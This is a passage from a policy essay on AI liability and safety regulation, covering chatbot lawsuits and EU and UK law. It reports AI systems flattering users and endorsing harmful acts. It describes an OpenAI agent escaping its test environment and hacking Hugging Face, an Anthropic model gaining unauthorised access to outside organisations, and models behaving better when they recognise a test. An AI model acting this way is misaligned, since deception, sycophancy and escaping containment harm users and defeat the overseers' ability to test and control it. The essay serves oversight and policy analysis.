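Sycophancy was a known hazard. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But nobody had turned any of this into a test that could stop a release. Fisher-Price had likewise launched the Rock 'n Play without answering its own safety committee's question.

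OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the update had a problem. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few physical products could be withdrawn so quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who had a great many conversations in those few days. Users had received little warning, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

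OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but it was still GPT-4o, the model whose sycophancy had already worried some of the company's staff.

### Sycophancy since the update

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.

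OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported results on prompts designed to draw out sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where a lower score means less sycophancy. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would also test new models for emotional reliance and for their replies to people in a mental health emergency. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, over the objections of users who had become attached to the model.

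Other evidence suggests that the problem persists. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, compared replies from 11 language models with human replies to the same requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or harm. In the study's experiments, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated those replies more highly, so a company can't rely on its customers to complain. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

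OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier. Nobody could say exactly when during that year the use became foreseeable.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

In the United States, most attempts to enforce a safety duty for chatbots have come from injured people and their families. The law usually lets them recover damages for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless, but courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because product liability law covered the physical book but not the advice in it.

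A chatbot gives advice, like the encyclopedia, but it is also engineered software. The leading ruling on whether that makes it a product came in a case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

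Sycophancy can look like either expression or design. A single flattering reply looks like expression, but a reward signal that makes flattering replies more likely in millions of conversations looks like design. OpenAI's own account of the April update describes such a signal. This makes the account useful to people suing the company, which may discourage other developers from being as open about their mistakes.

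### Proving a defect and a cause

Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court lets plaintiffs prove a design defect in either of two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker has to prove that the benefits of the design outweighed its risks. The second way puts much of the burden on the company, as section 40 of Britain's 1974 workplace law does.

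The judge in the Leachco case wanted to see a safer product for comparison. One may be easier to find for a chatbot, because the developer often has an earlier or later version that behaved better. For anyone harmed during those few days in April 2025, the obvious comparison would be the version that OpenAI restored.

Causation is harder to prove. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. He died about two weeks before the April update, so the case concerns the design of GPT-4o more generally. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safety measures in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT.

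Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, though less readily when the defendant could foresee it. A family also has to argue about what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. The evidence is unusually good in that a transcript records everything the chatbot told the user, whereas nobody recorded how the babies in the Podster cases came to be in danger. But a transcript can't show what a desperate person would have done after a better answer, and many people who confide in a chatbot were already in distress when they started.

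### The state of the lawsuits

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and the suits probably contributed to that change.

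The suits against OpenAI have multiplied. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on one by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October. Four came from people represented by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that had already helped file a dozen others in California's courts. Many of the earlier cases now form a single coordinated proceeding, which the new ones are expected to join. One of them, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

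Social media cases give some idea of how a jury might react. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. A chatbot case would differ because the company's own system writes the words, so the company may find it harder to blame someone else for the content.

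Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. The states also present sycophancy as a way to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's accounts of the April update describe a training mistake, not a plan to manipulate users or make them dependent, but the company did release the update because users liked it.

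A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. However, such a suit punishes a company for promising too much. A developer could respond by making its chatbot safer, but advertising its safety less is much cheaper.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As under the old rules, a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

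The Directive settles part of the American argument by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It also covers medically recognised harm to mental health. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A maker is normally not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when it first supplied the product, but it can't use that defence if its own update introduced the defect.

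Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive gives them several ways to do so. For example, a woman in Munich might stop taking her medication after her chatbot agreed with her, over several weeks, that it was poisoning her, and end up in hospital with a psychotic episode. If her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the results of its sycophancy tests. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective.

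If the company does hand over the files, they may be too technical for her to prove anything with them. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that what she alleges is at least likely. She would not have to explain which reward signal made the chatbot agree with her. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

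The company might argue that the harm came from information, which the Directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a reader's claim against an Austrian newspaper that had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's reply is also advice, but the software produces it, and a tendency to agree with everyone is a property of the software, so the woman in Munich should have the better argument. No court has yet had the chance to apply the new rules to a chatbot.

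National law may also let a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for sycophancy, because researchers had measured it in language models well before 2025.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026), Germany's new law took effect that day and makes manufacturers liable for damage from missing security updates as well as faulty software. A directive binds governments, so if a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company. The courts would apply the old national law, interpreting it as far as possible to fit the Directive.

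This kind of liability does not require anyone to list the hazards, so it is well suited to a fault like sycophancy. But it compensates only people who have suffered a recognised kind of damage and are willing to sue. Someone who ended a marriage because a chatbot encouraged them to would probably receive no compensation.

### Britain's online duty of care

Britain has tried to prevent online harm through a regulator. The idea began as a general duty of care, which the legal scholar Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin modelled partly on the 1974 workplace duties. The government adopted it in a 2019 white paper under Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible. In evidence recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Wright recalled choosing between this approach and a list of dos and don'ts, which he still thinks goes out of date "almost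 as soon as you have finished writing it".

The Online Safety Act 2023 keeps much of that structure. It applies to search engines and to services where users share content, such as social networks (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Companies must reduce the risk that people use their services for illegal activity, and protect children from harmful material, including content that encourages suicide or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and issues codes of practice on how to comply.

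The codes have reintroduced a list by recommending particular measures for particular kinds of service. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that the Act requires these measures to be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what to do. Woods told the committee that Ofcom had concentrated on things the Act specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages. She had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, complained that Ofcom reads the duty on illegal content too narrowly, because it denies that companies have to look for such content proactively.

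Ofcom has found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect, according to the committee's chair. Wright suggested that new harms may be appearing as fast as companies deal with old ones. The finding is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the measures have not done much yet.

### The gap over chatbots

Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social media and search engines in mind. It can cover a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its output with each other, but not one that only generates its own replies for one person. The chair of a Commons committee says in Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* that ministers and Ofcom gave MPs conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI.

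The gap became obvious in early 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where the images circulated. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app. Grok could produce the same image in both places, but the law treated them differently because users could share posts only on X.

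That month the UK Government promised to "move fast" to put all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. In the spring the House of Lords voted for a new criminal offence concerning chatbots, but the Commons rejected it. The government preferred a power to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, and Parliament included one in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The law firm CMS describes the power as broad. Regulations are easier to revise than an Act, which helps when technology changes so quickly, but the power doesn't protect anyone until ministers make regulations under it.

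On 8 December 2026 the government began a consultation on how to use it. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies covered by the new rules would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Eight in ten British children already use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and some children and adults turn to them for companionship.

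Even when the regulations are made, they will probably not cover most sycophancy, because the power to make them concerns illegal content. Encouraging somebody to commit suicide is a crime in Britain, so a chatbot that did this would come under the new duties. But it is legal to tell someone that a bad business idea will make them rich, or to agree repeatedly with a lonely person that all their friends are against them. If the April 2025 update were released again, the model would produce nothing illegal in most conversations.

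### Whether following a code should be enough

Under section 49 of the Act, a provider of a regulated user-to-user or search service that adopts all the relevant measures in a code counts as having complied with the duty. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. It protects a company more than a harmonised standard protects a toaster maker, because Ofcom must treat a company that follows the code as compliant, even if its service still poses a serious risk that the code does not mention.

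The best argument for the safe harbour is certainty. A company facing a fine of a tenth of its revenue should be able to find out what the law requires. Without a clear answer, it might delete lawful posts as a precaution, which is a greater worry when regulating speech than when regulating physical products. Listed measures are also easier to enforce, because Ofcom can check whether a company has adopted one without proving that its whole service is too risky. A company with a better measure can use it instead, as long as it keeps a record and explains how it meets the duty.

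Charities and several companies objected when Ofcom consulted on the codes. Some charities feared that companies would drop protections that went beyond the code, and 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* warned of a "race to the bottom". Airbnb argued that a prescriptive code could lead a company to adopt the recommended measure when a different one would work better. Google and the trade body techUK worried that companies using alternatives would be penalised. Companies have less reason to use an alternative if only following the code guarantees protection from penalties.

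The most serious objection is that section 49 excuses a company from acting on a risk it has already found if the code leaves that risk out. The Act still requires companies to assess their risks. But a company could record that its service makes some teenagers feel worse, adopt every measure in the code, leave the problem alone and still comply.

The Online Safety Act Network, a group that Woods advises, proposed adding a measure to the codes telling companies to address every risk identified in their own assessments. Ofcom prefers to add specific measures over time as it gathers evidence. That is a reasonable way to improve a list, but each new hazard has to harm enough people to produce the evidence before Ofcom adds a measure for it. The network's proposal would be harder to reconcile with the requirement for clear and detailed measures, since "address every risk" nearly restates the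 duty.

A compromise would be to limit the safe harbour to the risks that a code covers, as product law limits the presumption of conformity. Companies would keep their certainty about known problems such as illegal images, but would have to justify their decisions about other risks. If Ofcom had written a chatbot code at the start of 2025, it would probably have included age checks and tests for illegal content, and few people would have thought of adding flattery. Without this limit, OpenAI could have followed that code and released the April update with the law's full protection, although its staff already knew about the risk.

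## General-purpose models and the duty to look for unlisted hazards

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models covers models that can do many different tasks. Its safety and security chapter names four severe risks that every signatory must examine and requires each signatory to search for others. At least on paper, a company cannot leave a risk alone because no listed measure covers it, whereas Britain's online safety codes allow this.

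The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), that threshold covered every leading model when the Code came out in July 2025. The chairs who led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, assumed that the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

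### Four named risks and a search

The four named risks are that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that people lose control of it, that it makes serious cyberattacks easier, and that it manipulates people on a large scale. Experts had argued about these dangers for years, so naming them saves each company from rediscovering them.

The company starts by considering five broad types of harm, which are harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must list the risks of these types that its model could create, considering what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access people will give it. It must also use what it knows about past incidents, including those involving similar models. It then picks out the systemic risks, which are broadly those that come with advanced capabilities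 and could spread widely.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that manages people's bank accounts. An employee considering risks to "society as a whole" asks what would happen if a false rumour spread that a bank was failing. One assistant moving its owner's savings elsewhere would do no harm, but two million assistants running on the same model might all do so within a minute. The bank could then actually fail, a hazard that none of the four named risks describes.

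The search for unlisted hazards covers only systemic risks, so it doesn't cover a model giving one pensioner bad tax advice. Sycophancy could count as a systemic risk, because ChatGPT has so many users and the Code includes public mental health in its examples of what to consider, but someone at OpenAI would have had to propose it.

### From analysis to reporting

The company must then analyse each risk it has identified. It gathers evidence, tests the model, works out step by step how the harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. In the bank example, it might show the rumour to 10,000 simulated assistants and count how many move money.

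A test like this can only confirm a hazard somebody has already thought of. The Code therefore also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, included this in a sample safety framework based on the Code, as a way to discover "unexpected behaviors and properties". Testers sometimes find such behaviour while measuring something else. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the capabilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action over ten test runs.

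The company then sets limits. For the four named risks, it must define tiers based on what a model can do, such as "can guide a novice through making a known toxin", and describe the protections each tier requires. For risks it found itself, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit them. The company in the bank example might decide that no more than 1% of assistants may move money within an hour of an unconfirmed report. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a risk. But the company chooses the limits, as it does under Article 9 of the Act, and a company keen to release a model has a reason to choose lenient ones.

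If a risk is above the limit, the company has to reduce it, for instance by making the assistants wait for their owners' approval before moving large sums. The company must then start the assessment again from the first step, since a fix can create a new hazard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The process applies before a release and before a significant update.

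Finally, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must also describe how the company intends the model to behave, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains. Reviewers can then compare the model's actual behaviour with that description and notice departures, even if they have no name for the hazard. The company must update the report when it has reason to doubt its conclusion, and at least every six months for the most capable models. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

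A company must also have outside evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

### What legal weight the Code has

The Code is voluntary. The binding duties are in Article 55 of the Act, which requires companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, a company may rely on the Code to show that it meets these duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the "default and straightforward means" of doing this.

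A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it has an adequate alternative. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, so a company that signs the Code of Practice gets less legal protection than a manufacturer that follows such a standard. The main benefit of signing is a method that the Commission has already accepted as adequate. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

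This level of protection seems about right for a method with such a short record. If a signatory follows every step but misses something dangerous, the Commission can still act, whereas Ofcom could not. But companies can't be sure in advance that their search was good enough.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

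The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most advanced models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests went to more than 30 providers, and some concerned copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

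Two incidents that summer had made the safety questions more urgent. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

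OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions. Asking for every instance is a good way to look for unlisted hazards, because the companies can't limit their answers to the kinds of incident officials already know about.

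These requests are not findings that either company broke the law. The AI Office may struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

### Estimating what a list misses

A company's list of hazards will leave something out, however carefully the company searches. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their codebreaking work in the Second World War.

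Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports about a model and sorts them into kinds. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Some kinds appear dozens of times, but 30 of the reports are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is the number of these one-off reports divided by the total:

30 / 1,000 = 3%

This works because we can take any report out of the pile and treat it as the next to arrive. If it is one of the 30, the other 999 contain nothing like it, so it would have been a surprise. Doing this with each report in turn gives 30 surprises in 1,000 tries.

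The company can use this method without knowing what the missing hazards are. If the figure falls over time, the company's list is probably becoming more complete. But the figure does not measure how severe the missing hazards are, and one of them could do more harm than everything reported so far. The figure also depends on how finely the staff sort the reports. Putting all dangerous medical advice in one category produces fewer one-off reports than creating a category for each drug.

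The estimate assumes that the next report will come from the same mix of incidents as the earlier ones, but an update can change that mix. Suppose 5% of the reports about the new version describe kinds of incidents that the old version could not produce, and the rest follow the old pattern. The chance that the next report describes a new kind of incident is then 5% + (95% × 3%), or about 8%, and the company could not detect the difference from the 1,000 old reports. If it started a new count after each update, it would have too few reports, the same problem as with Waymo's miles.

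Under-reporting can cause an even larger error, because Good–Turing predicts the next report, and many incidents are never reported. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request but rarely when it flatters them. Suppose people report one in 10 incidents of familiar kinds but only one in 100 of the kinds not yet on the list. Of the next 100 reports, the 97 of familiar kinds would represent 970 incidents, and the three of new kinds would represent 300. New kinds would therefore make up about 24% of incidents but only 3% of reports.

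Current law does little to correct this. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found no duty to report near misses. They cite figures from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% increase could reflect more harm, more reporting, or both.

A company would get a better estimate of how often problems occur by reviewing a random sample of conversations, while protecting users' privacy, than by waiting for complaints. The reviewers would still have to recognise problems they had never seen before.

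### When a model can recognise a test

A company can look for unlisted hazards with tests before release, but tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognise them. Test questions often differ from ordinary use. They may describe an implausible company or offer a temptation that seldom arises in real work. A model trained on large amounts of text, including descriptions of such tests, can pick up on these clues. If it behaves better when the clues are present, its test results are much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This can happen without anyone planning it, if training rewarded good behaviour more consistently in situations that look like tests than in other situations.

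The rule of three shows how quickly the evidence weakens as a model recognises more of its tests. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its tests. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the tests it does not recognise provide evidence about ordinary use.

| Tests the model recognises | Tests that count as evidence | Upper limit on failure rate in ordinary use |
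|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

If the model recognises every test, the 3,000 passes set no limit. The developer usually doesn't know which row of the table applies.

Volkswagen created the same problem deliberately. It sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could detect official emissions tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and American regulators accused the company in September 2015. The EU later added a road test to its approval procedure.

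Volkswagen's engineers had written the software to cheat, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A learning system may behave differently when tested even though nobody decided that it should and there is no cheating code to find. As with Volkswagen, the remedy is to observe the product in real use. Developers can build tests from real conversations, compare a model's behaviour before and after release, and study its internal workings for signs that it is treating a situation as a test.

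Making tests more realistic can make them more dangerous. An agent with access to real systems gets fewer clues that it is in a test, but it can also damage those systems. OpenAI's agent was supposed to be inside a testing environment when it hacked Hugging Face.

### Safety cases

When no single test is convincing, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that British law requires for offshore oil platforms. The developer makes a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

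Suppose a company wants to study a model that is good at hacking. The company's main claim is that the model is very unlikely to reach any outside computer during a year of tests. The first supporting claim is that the model runs on an isolated network, and engineers who have tried to break out of it put the chance of an escape at 1 in 100. The second is that an alarm would stop the model in time, because it stopped 196 of 200 simulated escapes, a failure rate of 2%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or a 1 in 5,000 chance that the model reaches an outside computer.

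This multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently. If the network and the alarm rely on the same login system, a model that took control of it could defeat both, and the true chance of both failing might be close to 1 in 100. A reviewer can also question whether the simulated escapes resembled what the model would try. Reviewers can find these weaknesses more easily in a written argument than in a folder of test results.

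A safety case can also cover unlisted hazards if it relies on a general barrier. Keeping a model on an isolated network helps against methods of attack that the engineers never imagined, just as keeping Waymo's cars off freeways protects freeway construction workers whatever the fault in the software. But the company has to give up this isolation when it releases the model, and the safety case then depends much more on predicting how the model will behave.

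OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

The Nimrod Review, a British inquiry, is the best-known warning about safety cases. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and suggested calling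 them "risk cases", to encourage the people writing them to look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe.

A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find that it is safe. British offshore operators must get a regulator to accept their safety case before they start work, but the law lets OpenAI judge its own safety case. Under the EU's Code, a company sends the AI Office a Model Report but does not need the office's approval to release the model.

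### Models that never go on sale

OpenAI's announcement followed a problem with a research model that was not on sale. The model had gained limited internet access, so the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

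Product safety law would probably not have required any of these measures, because its duties usually begin when a company puts a product on the market. That timing works for toasters, since a faulty prototype in a workshop can't harm customers, but a prototype model with internet access can harm people who have never dealt with the company. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

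Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this places laboratory testing outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. But The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents.

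Virkkunen's position has some support in the law. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as from its use. The Code also applies to a model's whole lifecycle, "including during development that occurs before and after" it goes on the market. These provisions support that position if the company sells the model, and perhaps if it sells a closely related one. If the company keeps the model entirely to itself, the lawyers seem to have the better argument.

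Other laws apply under different conditions. Section 3 of Britain's 1974 workplace law covers only risks to health and safety, but it applies to how an employer runs its business, so it can cover a dangerous experiment that never leads to a product. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

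The EU would do better to start the duty to assess risks when a model passes a set level of capability, or when a company first connects it to outside systems. This would put some burden on harmless research, which the exemption is presumably meant to prevent, so the duty should apply only to the most capable models.

### Regulating models or their uses

Some researchers think it is a mistake to regulate general-purpose models at all. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should concentrate on uses and their effects. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help choose tenants, and these uses have few risks in common. A rule for the model itself therefore has to rely on technical properties such as computing power, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. The paper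 describes the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

A system with one task is easier to evaluate than a general-purpose model. The evaluator of a hiring tool knows what the tool is supposed to predict, can test it only on job applications and can compare the results with known outcomes. Another evaluator can then repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may have little connection with how well the model does a particular job.

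This argument is convincing for hazards that arise from a particular use. It is fine for a model to tell an adult lighting a stove where to find matches. The problem with Kumma was that FoloToy had put the model in a teddy bear, and toy law is a better way to deal with that than a rule for all models.

This argument is less convincing for dangers that a model brings to every use. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every system built on it inherits them. A toy maker cannot realistically discover that the model it rents could help somebody design a pathogen, and it could not remove that ability if it did. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents took place during testing, so rules about how customers use a model would not have helped. The law needs duties for both developers and the companies that build on their models, but outside the EU, none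 of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, raise a different objection to process rules like those in the Code. Such rules require a company to identify risks, introduce safeguards, monitor for failures and then improve the safeguards. This depends on people being able to foresee what a system will do and control it. An AI agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, so people may be unable to do either. Knowledge is also split between the developer and its customers, as it is with the warehouse robot. Microsoft funded the research and, as a large supplier of AI, has an interest in how the law divides responsibility, though the proposal to extend regulation to suppliers would be unlikely to reduce its own obligations.

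The objection is a serious one for the Code, since every later step depends on the first. But a company can restrict an agent without foreseeing what it will do. Cutting off its internet access, capping its spending and ensuring that a person can stop it will help against many hazards. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only a list of risks and a safeguard for each.

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum defend process rules in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), arguing that AI varies too much and changes too fast for fixed barriers, so the law should require firms to manage their own risks under supervision. They compare this to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but protects people only if somebody holds it. There is some evidence that this approach can work. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories in states that required pollution-prevention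 plans reduced their toxic releases more than other factories did. But those factories knew which chemicals to measure, so their task was closer to the lighter test than to the search for unlisted risks.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, recommended that governments start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build the expertise to do so. More detailed rules would follow as regulators learned what worked. The EU has in effect followed this sequence, adopting broad duties in 2024, adding procedures through the Code in 2025 and beginning enforcement in 2026. But regulators' expertise has lagged, and without it each company largely decides for itself what a broad principle requires.

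Some precautions may be ready to become detailed rules. For example, after the incidents of 2026, it would be fairly easy to write a rule that the most capable models must be trained without live internet access, and to check that companies follow it. Some companies would object that this slows their research, but OpenAI already trains its frontier models this way.
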